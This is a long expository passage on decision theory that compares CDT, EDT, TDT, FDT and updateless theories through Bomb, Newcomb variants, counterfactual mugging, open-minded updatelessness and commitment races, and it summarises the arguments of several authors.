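Demski replies that the agent should judge its policy by the probabilities it had before it looked, which MacAskill's description gives. He compares the agent to a gambler who accepts a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, loses, and complains that the bet was irrational. He adds that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind how agents come to face it, and an agent that would take the left-hand box will almost never face this one.

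A gambler who has lost usually has nothing left to decide, whereas the agent in Bomb can still save its life for $100, so it is more like a losing gambler who could leave without paying and never hear from the casino again. Everybody agrees that the bet was a good one, but they disagree about whether that gives the loser a reason to pay.

MacAskill also objects to using earlier probabilities. Suppose you once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but have since tasted both and prefer hummus. By your earlier probabilities avocado looks better, yet you should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that the earlier probabilities are for comparing policies, and a policy can depend on what you learn. Even by those probabilities, choosing whichever sandwich you turn out to like is a better policy than choosing avocado regardless. An updateless agent can therefore act on what it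 learns from tasting the sandwiches. Its choices differ from those of an agent that updates in cases like Bomb, where what it would do after seeing a bomb affects whether there is one.

One commenter on MacAskill's essay asks what the simulation saw, and the recommendation to burn also depends on the answer. If the simulation saw an empty left-hand box, the best policy is to take the left-hand box when it is empty and the right-hand box when the left holds a bomb, so an updateless agent would pay the $100. The theories disagree only if the simulation saw a bomb too.

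In that case the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation. Even so, Neal's argument about Newcomb's problem gives a causal agent little reason to take the left-hand box, which holds the bomb. Let *s* be the probability that the agent is the simulation, and suppose the agent cares how much money the real person keeps. The left-hand box is better only if *s* × $100 is greater than (1 − *s*) × *D*. If *D* is $10 million, *s* would have to be above 99.999%.

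The agent must also be extremely confident in the predictor. If the predictor's chance of error is *e*, the left-hand policy has an expected cost of *e* × *D*, so with the same *D* it beats paying $100 only if *e* is below one in 100,000. If the agent thought there was a 1% chance that the predictor errs once in every hundred cases, its overall *e* would be at least one in 10,000, and it should pay even according to FDT. MacAskill rules out such doubts by stipulation, which is legitimate in a thought experiment, but a real agent could seldom rule them out.

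Another commenter suggests that even a purely selfish person would want to bind herself to taking the left-hand box before opening her eyes. The reply is that she didn't bind herself, and that given her selfish values it is now rational for her to take the right-hand one. Someone in the thread then accepts this.

### Which verdicts belong to TDT and which to FDT

Critics direct Bomb at FDT. It is less clear what TDT recommends, because its rule leaves open whether an agent should hold its observations fixed when it compares the possible outputs of its computation. If it does, the million is in the transparent box whatever the computation outputs, and taking both boxes gets the agent $1,000 more. If it doesn't, it compares the two policies and takes one box. Yudkowsky's aim of matching Gloria's choices supports one-boxing wherever the problem is decision-determined. In a passage that MacAskill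 quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly describe an FDT agent as choosing by imagining worlds in which its observations were different.

| | CDT | EDT | TDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box, predictor models the agent's reasoning | both | one | one | one |
| Opaque box, predictor uses only nationality | both | one | both | both |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy | defect | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
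| Transparent boxes, million visible | both | both | depends on observations | one |
| Bomb, simulation also saw a bomb | right | right | depends on observations | left |

The same question arises for Parfit's hitchhiker once he is home, since he can see that the driver has rescued him. A timeless agent that treated the rescue as fixed would keep the $100. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* therefore distinguishes a "TDT-style" understanding of FDT from an updateless one, and Demski calls FDT a name for a family of theories, with UDT as the clearer example.

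MacAskill describes a predictor who uses only nationality. Perhaps Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both. A predictor who knows this isn't running anyone's computation, so on the most natural reading FDT treats the correlation as a statistical regularity and recommends taking both boxes, as does TDT. MacAskill objects that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. Demski is willing to accept two-boxing with such weak predictors. He also suggests that the agent's reasoning might be linked to that of some other Scots. If a tenth of Scots take both boxes because of a fairy tale they all read as children, then if one of them chose differently, the rest of that tenth might too, though perhaps that wouldn't be enough to change the prediction.

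It can also be hard to decide when two processes run the same computation. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign whenever ours does not, and vice versa. Whether it does the same sums depends on what people there mean by the sign. If the same is true of a predictor's simulation, there may be no fact about whether it ran the agent's computation, and so no fact about how many boxes FDT recommends taking. Demski considers this a big challenge, but thinks anyone who explains minds in terms of computation faces it too.

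### Which agents to compare

Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, objects to its advice for people who are already in trouble. Suppose a man has a secret that would ruin him, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer predicts people's reactions extremely well but not perfectly, and the man is certain he will never face anything similar again. FDT tells him to refuse, because blackmailers seldom threaten people who would refuse. Schwarz calls this insane, since the threat has already arrived and the man can no longer avoid it. He concedes that this is not much of an objection, because neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

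The advice again requires a very good predictor. If blackmailers threaten nearly everyone who would pay, paying costs about $1 on average. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing costs less only if blackmailers threaten fewer than one in a million of those who would refuse. Otherwise an FDT agent would also pay.

Schwarz's more important point is that whether FDT agents do better depends on which agents one compares. Among people who have received the threat, those who pay lose $1 and those who refuse are ruined, but among everyone with a secret, those who would refuse may do better because few of them are ever threatened. One defender of FDT replied that the cases in which FDT agents lose could never occur with perfect predictors and are rare with very good ones. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish FDT agents often do better across a whole population. He thinks a fairer test is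 which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however people came to face them, and CDT generally does better on that test. He admits that he can't prove this is the better test.

He also describes a man who knows that having children would make his life miserable, and has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends having children. A causal agent in his place stays childless and is happier. The defender answers that agents who reason like the man are more likely to exist. This answer works only if the man's existence counts as something his choice can still secure, but he already has no doubt that he exists.

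Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* raises the same question about dispositions. In a variant called Newcomb's Revenge, a demon fills the opaque box only for people it judges would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge problem itself. If the demon judges 90% of people correctly, those disposed to one-box in the original problem average $101,000, and those disposed to two-box average $901,000. One-boxers are $799,000 ahead in Newcomb's problem and $800,000 behind in this one, so someone equally likely to face either would do slightly better as a two-boxer.

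Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claims to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the dilemma itself. Newcomb's Revenge isn't fair. Schwarz answers that a causal theorist would call the original problem unfair too, because the outcome depends on the contents of a box the agent can't control. But in Newcomb's Revenge, unlike in the original, the agents who end up rich act no differently from those who end up poor, so the case can't show that anyone chose badly in it. It does show that the best disposition depends on which problems an agent will meet. One reader objected that demons like this are rare, while people who offer or withhold trust according to character are common.

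Schwarz proposes to get the benefits of trustworthiness by giving agents different desires instead of a different decision theory. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose that each player values the other's payoff as much as its own. Cooperating is then worth 6 against a cooperator and 5 against a defector, while defecting is worth 5 against a cooperator and 2 against a defector, so a causal agent cooperates. Cooperation dominates as soon as the other player's payoff counts for more than two-thirds as much as one's own. A causal agent with enough pride would also refuse to pay a blackmailer. Such desires may well explain how people trust each other, but Schwarz's caring agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He thinks such problems practically never arise in worlds like ours.

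### Can the lack of a commitment device excuse a theory?

Another defence of CDT attributes its bad results to the agent's inability to bind itself. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne suggested this in 2004 about cases like Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last, and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he finishes within two minutes. Eating the whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces she will be expelled from Eden, a loss of 10 units. Whatever she does about the other pieces, accepting one more makes her slightly better off, so she accepts them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself, she would commit to stopping after, say, the hundredth piece, and would get nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden.

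This defence relies on what Meacham calls the Binding Principle, on which a theory's counterintuitive results don't count against it if they arise only for agents who can't bind themselves. He points out that the principle protects EDT better than CDT. An evidential agent that could bind itself would commit to taking one box before looking into the transparent boxes, and would then usually find the million. A causal agent that could bind itself would still be poor if the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born.

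The Binding Principle also protects evidential agents in Arntzenius's betting case. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. A causal agent ignores her, backs the Yankees every time and expects to finish $7 ahead. An evidential agent reasons that it would rather win $2 than $1 if it is going to win, and would rather lose $1 than $2 if it is going to lose. It therefore backs the Red Sox every time and expects to finish $7 behind. A causal theorist could then ask the evidential theorist why *she* isn't rich, but the Binding Principle lets the evidential theorist reply that she would have bound herself to bet on the Yankees.

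Meacham nevertheless rejects the principle. An agent that can bind itself has more acts to choose from, so it faces a different decision problem. A theory that gives good advice in that problem can still be faulted for giving bad advice in the original one. Omniscience would also help an agent, but nobody thinks a theory may therefore give bad advice to agents who lack it. Meacham does accept a weaker principle, that a bad result doesn't count against any particular theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. This doesn't help CDT, because other rules do avoid these results.

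Schwarz has more sympathy for the idea that ideally rational agents would be able to bind themselves. But he thinks an agent bound to take one box doesn't decide anything when the time comes, and only carries out its plan like an automaton. So on his view, a rational agent might end up taking one box, but could never rationally decide to.

### Acting as one would have bound oneself to act

Meacham describes a rule that gives agents the benefit of binding without requiring them to bind themselves. A *comprehensive strategy* assigns an act to every decision problem an agent might face, where a problem includes what the agent then believes and wants. The value of a strategy *S* is

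V(*S*) = Σ p₀(*w* : *S*) × u₀(*w*),

where the sum runs over all possible worlds *w*, and u₀ is the agent's initial utility function. In the evidential version, p₀(*w* : *S*) is the initial probability of *w* given that the agent follows *S*. In the causal version, it is the initial probability that *w* would come about if the agent followed *S*. The agent should perform whatever act the best strategy assigns to its present problem. Meacham calls this "committal" decision theory in his 2009 draft and "cohesive" decision theory in the published version.

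This rule requires the agent to do what it would have bound itself to do, whether or not it had the power, foresight or willpower to bind itself. McClennen's resolute chooser, by contrast, must actually have adopted a plan. Under the rule, Eve stops after finitely many pieces. An agent following the evidential version leaves the $1,000 when both it and the million are visible, and takes the left-hand box in Bomb.

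The causal version would not always give the same recommendation. It recommends taking both boxes if the predictor finished her work before the agent formed its first beliefs. Son-of-CDT makes the same kind of exception, but its cutoff is the moment the agent rewrites itself.

People have asked Meacham why anyone should act on their initial beliefs instead of their current ones. He replies that the objection begs the question if it assumes that reasonable acts are those that maximise expected utility by current beliefs. Current beliefs still affect the choice, because they are part of the problem to which the strategy assigns an act. But he acknowledges that the rule has odd results. In one example, an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but expects that she would drink if she went. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the rule she should go, even though she will probably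 drink. Meacham presents the rule as avoiding certain faults of standard decision theory, and leaves open whether it is better overall.

Schwarz rejects the assumption that each act in the best plan must be rational when its time comes. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses an example from Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. In the example, a transparent box is empty, and an opaque box contains $100 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box. After choosing, but before seeing the contents, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

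An agent that trusts the predictor will bet that she was right. Knowing this, it can take one box and expect $125. But taking both boxes and betting that she was wrong would pay $50 more whatever she predicted ($175 instead of $125 if she predicted one box, −$25 instead of −$75 if she predicted two). Schwarz accepts that CDT permits a sequence of acts that the agent knows is worse than another available sequence. He doesn't think this is a fault, because the agent controls only its present act at each moment and should treat its later acts like those of another person. Two defectors in a Prisoner's Dilemma can likewise see that they would both have done better by cooperating, but neither can bring that about alone.

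### Applying CDT to dispositions as well as acts

MacAskill suggests that people attracted to FDT could keep most of what they like about it by applying CDT more widely. His *global* version applies the causal formula to anything that can be evaluated, including acts, dispositions, rules and characters. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting can then be the right act even though being a cooperator is the right disposition, if other people can tell what sort of person one is or will treat one better later. He doesn't consider this a contradiction, because a rational disposition can lead to an irrational act.

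An agent following Meacham's rule would regard its one-boxing as rational, whereas an agent that accepts global CDT is glad to be a one-boxer but still judges each act of one-boxing a mistake. Wei Dai objects to views like global CDT in a comment on *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*. Until someone rules out the simpler account that agents should always do what is rational, he doesn't want to concede that they should force their future selves to be irrational.

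Demski thinks global CDT might itself lead to FDT's answers, because it could evaluate the output of an algorithm for given inputs. If a predictor runs the same algorithm, changing that output also changes her prediction, so "one box" is the best output. A causal theorist can agree with this but deny that an agent in front of the boxes can change anything except its own act.

Evaluating its disposition instead of its act does not help an unwarned agent either, if it is evaluating whether to *become* a one-boxer. Acquiring the disposition now, like making a commitment too late, would be worthwhile only if it influenced how others treated the agent later. Global CDT can imply that the agent would have been better off as a one-boxer all along, but it gives the agent no reason to become one when the boxes are already in front of it.

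## What an agent would have committed to when it had not conceived of the problem

A timeless agent acts as if it had committed itself whenever a commitment would have been advantageous. In Newcomb's problem, it hardly matters which earlier standpoint we use to judge the advantage, because anyone who thinks about the boxes before the prediction will want to be committed to taking only one. In other problems, whether a commitment would have been advantageous depends on what we assume the agent knew when it made the imaginary commitment. Carlsmith suspects that a satisfactory theory will tell agents to follow the policy they would have wanted to commit to from a standpoint that leaves out some of their present knowledge. But he finds it "extremely unclear" which standpoint that is and which policy agents would want from it.

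### Counterfactual mugging

In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a predictor called Omega, who never lies, tosses a fair coin. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the agent would pay on tails. Omega will never come back, and paying has no other effects. Nesov adds that the coin is deterministic, so the agent can't suppose that another version of itself is collecting the money in another branch of a quantum universe.

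Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Omega doesn't have to be infallible. If it is right 90% of the time, people who would pay average $4,450 and people who would refuse average $500. Paying remains the better policy as long as Omega's accuracy is above 50.5%.

In Newcomb's problem, people who leave the visible $1,000 behind usually go home with a million. In Nesov's counterfactual mugging, people who hand Omega $100 get nothing back, because Omega would have given them the $10,000 only if the coin had fallen heads. One reader of Nesov's post defends paying by imagining that the coin did fall heads and Omega said it would have given you $10,000 if you were someone who pays. You would then wish you were, and such a person has to pay when the coin falls tails. Another reader replies that the coin has already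 fallen, so the chances are no longer even.

A symmetric version of the problem removes the bad luck. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if it would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. Agents that always pay gain $9,900 every time, and agents that always refuse gain nothing. A causal agent that has seen the coin still refuses, because the $10,000 depends on what it would have done if the coin had landed the other way, and paying now doesn't affect that.

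The comments on Nesov's post include a more familiar case. A company is selling the last two tickets in a $10,000 lottery for $100 each. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you with his own money, and it loses. Other readers agreed that you should pay him back, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But you presumably want to stay on good terms with Bob, and he might have given you the prize even if he had expected you not to repay him. To match the mugging, Bob would have to be a stranger you will never meet again, who would have withheld the prize from anyone he expected not to repay him.

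### Which agents pay

A causal agent that foresaw the game would bind itself to pay. Nesov suggests a contract under which it loses $1,000 if it refuses Omega, so on tails it would rather pay the $100. Signing the contract helps to cause Omega's prediction, so it is worth $4,950 by the causal formula. The agent could even sign after the toss, as long as it hadn't learned the result and Omega hadn't yet made its prediction. Once the agent knows that the coin fell tails, the contract can only cost it money. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* points out that MacAskill's global CDT doesn't help either, because an agent that has learned the result gives no weight to heads.

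On the usual reading of TDT, the agent first updates its beliefs on everything it has observed, then compares the possible outputs of its computation. After seeing tails, it gives no weight to what would have happened on heads, so it refuses to pay.

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed the theory that became known as UDT, which does without the separate step of updating. The agent asks, for each output *Y* it could give in response to its present observations, how probable each history *E* of the world would be if its algorithm gave that output. It then chooses the *Y* with the highest value of

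Σ P_Y(*E*) × U(*E*).

This sum still includes the histories in which the coin fell heads, because Omega's prediction there depends on the same output. In Dai's example, the agent starts with $100. If it outputs "pay", it ends with nothing when Omega asks for the money and $10,100 otherwise, an average of $5,050. If it outputs "refuse", it ends with $100 either way. Paying is again better by $4,950 on average, so the agent pays.

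As in the sandwich example, an updateless agent can still respond to evidence. Dai imagines one that must give the probability that the next ball drawn from an urn will be red, and earns a higher score for better forecasts. The urn starts with five red and five white balls, and drawn balls are not put back. The best policy is to give the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 if the first ball drawn is red. An agent that chooses its policy in advance will therefore make the same forecasts as one that updates after each ball.

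It is less certain that TDT refuses to pay Omega than that UDT pays. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* gives "no" as the answer for CDT and EDT, but describes TDT's answer as seemingly undefined. In the forum discussion *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?*, one participant calls TDT underspecified and reports that Nesov thinks one can set it up by hand to pay, though others are sceptical. One way would be to leave the result of the toss out of the facts the agent takes as given, but this amounts to adding UDT's treatment of observations to TDT. Another would be to suppose that Omega predicts by simulation, so that the agent might be the simulation. A TDT agent that cared about the real agent's money would then pay if it thought it had more than a 1 in 101 chance of being the simulation, but so would a causal agent.

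Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) claims that TDT handles 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen, including Parfit's hitchhiker. It adds that some problems remain open, and that Nesov and Dai may have solved one of them with their updateless theory. That problem was counterfactual mugging, which suggests that an agent following the original TDT would not pay in that case, or at least that it isn't clear the agent would.

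The table gives average results with an infallible Omega. "Foresaw" means that the agent knew of the game before the toss and the prediction.

| | Foresaw the game | Did not foresee it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal agent that can't commit | $0 | $0 |
| Causal agent with free commitments | $4,950 | $0 |
| Timeless agent that updates and makes no commitments | $0 | $0 |
| Updateless agent | $4,950 | $4,950 |

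So a committed causal agent can beat a timeless one if it anticipates the problem. The timeless agent could do as well by signing the same contract, but it would then need a commitment device for the same reason the causal agent does, and Yudkowsky counted that need against CDT. In the abstract of *Timeless Decision Theory*, he rightly claims only that causal agents would choose to imitate a timeless agent "on a large class of problems". A causal agent that expected to meet Omega would prefer to imitate an updateless agent.

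The same problem affects Reena's general resolution to do whatever Gloria would do. Gloria compares the average payoffs of different decision-types. People who pay average $4,950 if the description she reads begins before the toss, but −$100 if it begins after the coin has fallen tails. Reena's resolution therefore has to specify where the description begins. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* distinguishes plans that an agent could rationally choose in advance, if it were sure to follow them, from plans that it could rationally carry out step by step. An agent that updates on the coin could rationally choose a plan that includes paying Omega, if it were sure to follow it, but could not rationally carry it out step by step.

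### How much the agent should forget

To recommend paying, a theory must evaluate the agent's policy as if the agent didn't know how the coin fell. But the agent has also learned that Omega exists, and it isn't obvious whether to ignore that too.

A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* imagines another predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 only to people who would have refused to pay Omega. Let *n* be the probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − *n*) on average and refusing is worth $10,000*n*, so paying is better only if *n* is below about 33%.

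An agent facing Omega has excellent evidence that Omega exists and none that No-mega does. But if the agent has to evaluate its policy from before it received any evidence, the two may have seemed equally likely. In that case, the policy of refusing is worth $5,000 and the policy of paying only $2,475. If we add another predictor who rewards the people No-mega doesn't, and who is as likely as No-mega, the two cancel out and paying becomes the better policy again. The readers who debated this disagreed about whether an updateless agent may take Omega's appearance into account, and the calculation shows that the answer can determine whether the agent pays.

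Mathematical knowledge raises the same question. Suppose Omega uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, asks for $100 if the digit is odd, and would have given $10,000 if it had been even. An agent that has never calculated the digit would want to commit to paying. Should it still pay once it has worked out that the digit is odd? To justify paying, it would have to evaluate its policy as if it didn't know the digit, while still using the rest of its mathematical knowledge.

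Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, begins with a mugging that Omega repeats on a single coin flip. Suppose Omega asks fifty times on the same terms. An agent that pays every time loses $5,000 if the coin lands tails but would receive $500,000 if it landed heads, so before the toss its policy has an expected value of $247,500. An updateless agent keeps paying until its money runs out. Because of this kind of behaviour, LessWrong's topic page *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes UDT as in some senses unable to learn.

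### Three possible earlier selves

So far the agent has been forgetting things it knows. A different difficulty is that its earlier self may have lacked the concepts to describe the problem, which is the most serious failure of foresight. Suppose an agent has never thought about predictors until Omega explains the game. What would it have committed to?

On one interpretation, the question is what the agent's actual past self would have committed to, given the concepts it had then. If it had never thought about predictors, it would have made no commitment about them, unless it had adopted some general resolution that covered them. Acting as if one had committed would then cover no more problems than real commitments could have covered. The timeless agent still would not need commitment devices, but it would lose its advantage on problems that nobody had conceived of.

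One could instead imagine an ideal past self that has every concept and no evidence. It would have considered Omega, No-mega and every other possible predictor, so it would have a policy for any problem the agent could meet. But nobody can calculate this policy, and it would depend on the probability the ideal self initially gave each possibility. Two agents who follow the same rule might respond to Omega in opposite ways because their initial probabilities differ.

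A compromise is to give the past self the concepts the agent has today but not its observations. An agent that has just heard of counterfactual mugging would imagine having known about such games before the toss, and would pay if it thought Omega likely enough. This is easier to apply than the ideal standpoint because the agent only has to consider possibilities it has thought of. The agent still has to separate learning a concept from observing a fact, and Omega's visit provides both at once.

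### Open-minded updatelessness

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) try to make this compromise precise. They call it *awareness growth* when an agent conceives of a possibility it had not considered before. This differs from updating on evidence, which only changes the probabilities of possibilities the agent has already considered. An *open-minded* updateless agent responds to awareness growth by working out what probabilities it should have had at the start if it had known about the new possibility. It then follows the policy that looks best by those probabilities, among the policies consistent with its past actions. A *closed-minded* agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its old plan.

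The example is the game of Chicken, in which Alice and a predictor drive towards each other and each can dare (drive straight on) or swerve. The predictor moves first, after perfectly forecasting how Alice will respond. For Alice, a crash is worth −10, swerving while the predictor dares is worth −1, and daring while the predictor swerves is worth 0. A normal predictor dares if it expects her to swerve in response, and swerves if it expects her to dare whatever it does. So Alice adopts the policy of always daring, and expects the predictor to swerve.

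Alice has not thought of a crazy predictor, who dares no matter what she will do. Let *c* be the probability that the predictor is crazy.

| Alice's policy | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −10*c* |
| Swerve if the predictor dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Swerving is better if *c* is greater than 1/10. Suppose Alice first thinks of crazy predictors after she sees the predictor dare. If she is closed-minded, she dares, and she crashes if the predictor is crazy. If she is open-minded and decides that she should have given crazy predictors a probability of 1/2, she swerves, because always daring would have averaged −5.

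She doesn't update on this predictor having dared. If she decides she should have set *c* at 1/20, always daring averages −0.5, so she still dares. But a normal predictor would have foreseen this and swerved, so the one in front of her must be crazy, and she crashes. Her open-mindedness protects her only from possibilities she failed to consider. Like the agent in Bomb, she still accepts a terrible result if it seemed unlikely enough beforehand.

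Open-mindedness also lets other players exploit her. Suppose a normal predictor knows that Alice will swerve once she has thought of crazy predictors. It can then dare in order to make her think of them, and she gets −1 from a predictor that would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. She could prevent this by revising her plan only when the revision doesn't make her exploitable. In this game, she would then keep daring. Daring would lose her 5 on average instead of 1 with *c* at 1/2, so Macé and colleagues prefer the open-minded policy that can be exploited. They show that an agent can't always both follow the best policy by its revised probabilities and be protected from exploitation.

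Their definition leaves open how Alice should choose her revised probabilities. One proposal, called reverse Bayesianism, is that awareness growth should preserve the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities. If she had considered two types of predictor and thought one three times as likely as the other, it would stay three times as likely after she thought of a third. This doesn't help her set the probability of the third type, which determines whether she should swerve. Macé and colleagues also note that critics have argued the ratios shouldn't always stay the same, because a new possibility may affect how likely the old ones are relative to each other.

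*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* says that open-minded updatelessness "probably doesn't end up working", but doesn't explain why. The clearest difficulty is that its recommendations depend on probabilities the agent assigns after the fact. Someone who has just seen a predictor dare may find it hard to judge how likely crazy predictors should have seemed a minute earlier. Macé and colleagues also allow that an open-minded agent might want to become closed-minded, for example so that other agents could predict it more easily and would therefore take its commitments more seriously.

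A committed causal agent is therefore less flexible than an agent that only acts as if it had committed, but harder to provoke. A driver who has thrown out her steering wheel can't swerve, whatever new possibility occurs to her. An agent that can still swerve can reconsider, but other players who know this may provoke it into doing so. A causal agent could try to get the same flexibility by committing to an open-minded rule instead of an act, but it would then be just as open to provocation.

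### When both players act as if they had committed

The advantage of a commitment can also depend on whether somebody else has one. Suppose two players divide 10 units of utility. Each names a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands total 10 or less, each player gets what they demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing.

If one player had been committed to demanding 8 and the other had known this, the other would have demanded 2. So either player would have benefited from such a commitment. But if both act as if they had made it, their demands add up to 16 and both get 0. Two players who had never heard of commitments might have asked for 5 each.

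A sensible player can make this mistake. Let *y* be the probability that the other player will yield and take whatever is left, and suppose that otherwise it demands 8. Demanding 8 is worth 8*y*, while demanding 2 is worth 2 for certain, so demanding 8 is better whenever *y* is above 1/4. If both players think there is an even chance that the other will yield, they both demand 8, expecting 4 on average, and get nothing.

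Exact copies can avoid this if they follow TDT. Each knows that the other will make the same demand and that any demand above 5 would get nothing, so each demands 5. A causal agent would also have chosen 5 if it had committed itself before it was copied and the copy inherited the commitment. But most bargainers aren't copies, and they may not know how closely the other's reasoning resembles their own.

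### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents can come under pressure to commit before they have thought enough. He considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences, regardless of how their options came about. Such agents make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. In Chicken, the first of them to throw out the steering wheel wins, so each would like to commit before it learns what the other has committed to.

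An agent that works out what another will demand, and adjusts to it, has in effect moved second, even if neither has yet said anything. So an agent may want to settle its own policy before it thinks too carefully about the other's. Kokotajlo describes becoming updateless as making a whole set of commitments at once, so the great commitment can be part of the same race. He recalls once resolving to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he couldn't actually commit himself to anything.

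Even agents that only want to protect themselves can end up in conflict. In Kokotajlo's example, two artificial agents each commit to punishing bullies, but they have different standards for a reasonable demand. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the agents' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they divide 10 units, but the second agent can't use more than 6. The Nash solution gives them 5 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first agent 6.25 and the second 3.75. If each agent adopts the standard that favours it, their demands add up to 11.25, and if neither lowers its demand, both get nothing.

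An obvious objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they would have to do this thinking before committing, and the race gives each of them a reason to cut it short, since each gains by committing a little earlier than the others. They would do better as a group if they all waited. Another objection is that costly fights over threats are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that people care about their reputations and can't easily bind themselves for life, but a program might do so by changing its code. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, but fortunately couldn't make the threat binding.

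Another response is to make greedy demands unprofitable. A player who considers 5 fair and faces a firm demand for 8 could give in with a probability just below 5/8 and otherwise refuse. The greedy player then averages slightly less than 5, so it would have done better to ask for 5. If the players merely disagree about fairness, as in the example with 6.25 and 5, the second player would give in almost 80% of the time. The first would average about 5 and the second about 3, so both would do much better than getting nothing.

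Refusing gives an opponent a reason to lower its demand only if the opponent foresees the refusals and responds to them. An opponent that fixed its demand before considering them will not change it, and a player who refuses then loses too. Against a firm demand for 8, a player who sometimes refuses averages about 1.25, whereas always giving in would have earned it 2. The opponent may also have its own policy of punishing anyone who rejects what it considers a fair split. Each side then hopes that its policy will change the other's behaviour, and neither has a reason to adapt.

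Players could also try to avoid learning about each other's commitments. A driver in Chicken who wears a blindfold can't be intimidated by a missing steering wheel, and if the other driver knows about the blindfold, removing the wheel is pointless. The 2025 essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* relied on a similar idea, that an agent can resist another's influence by not simulating it until after committing. Its author later reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and now claims only that, if both sides have raced to commit and their demands overlap slightly, the proposed solution might keep the overlap from turning into a disaster.
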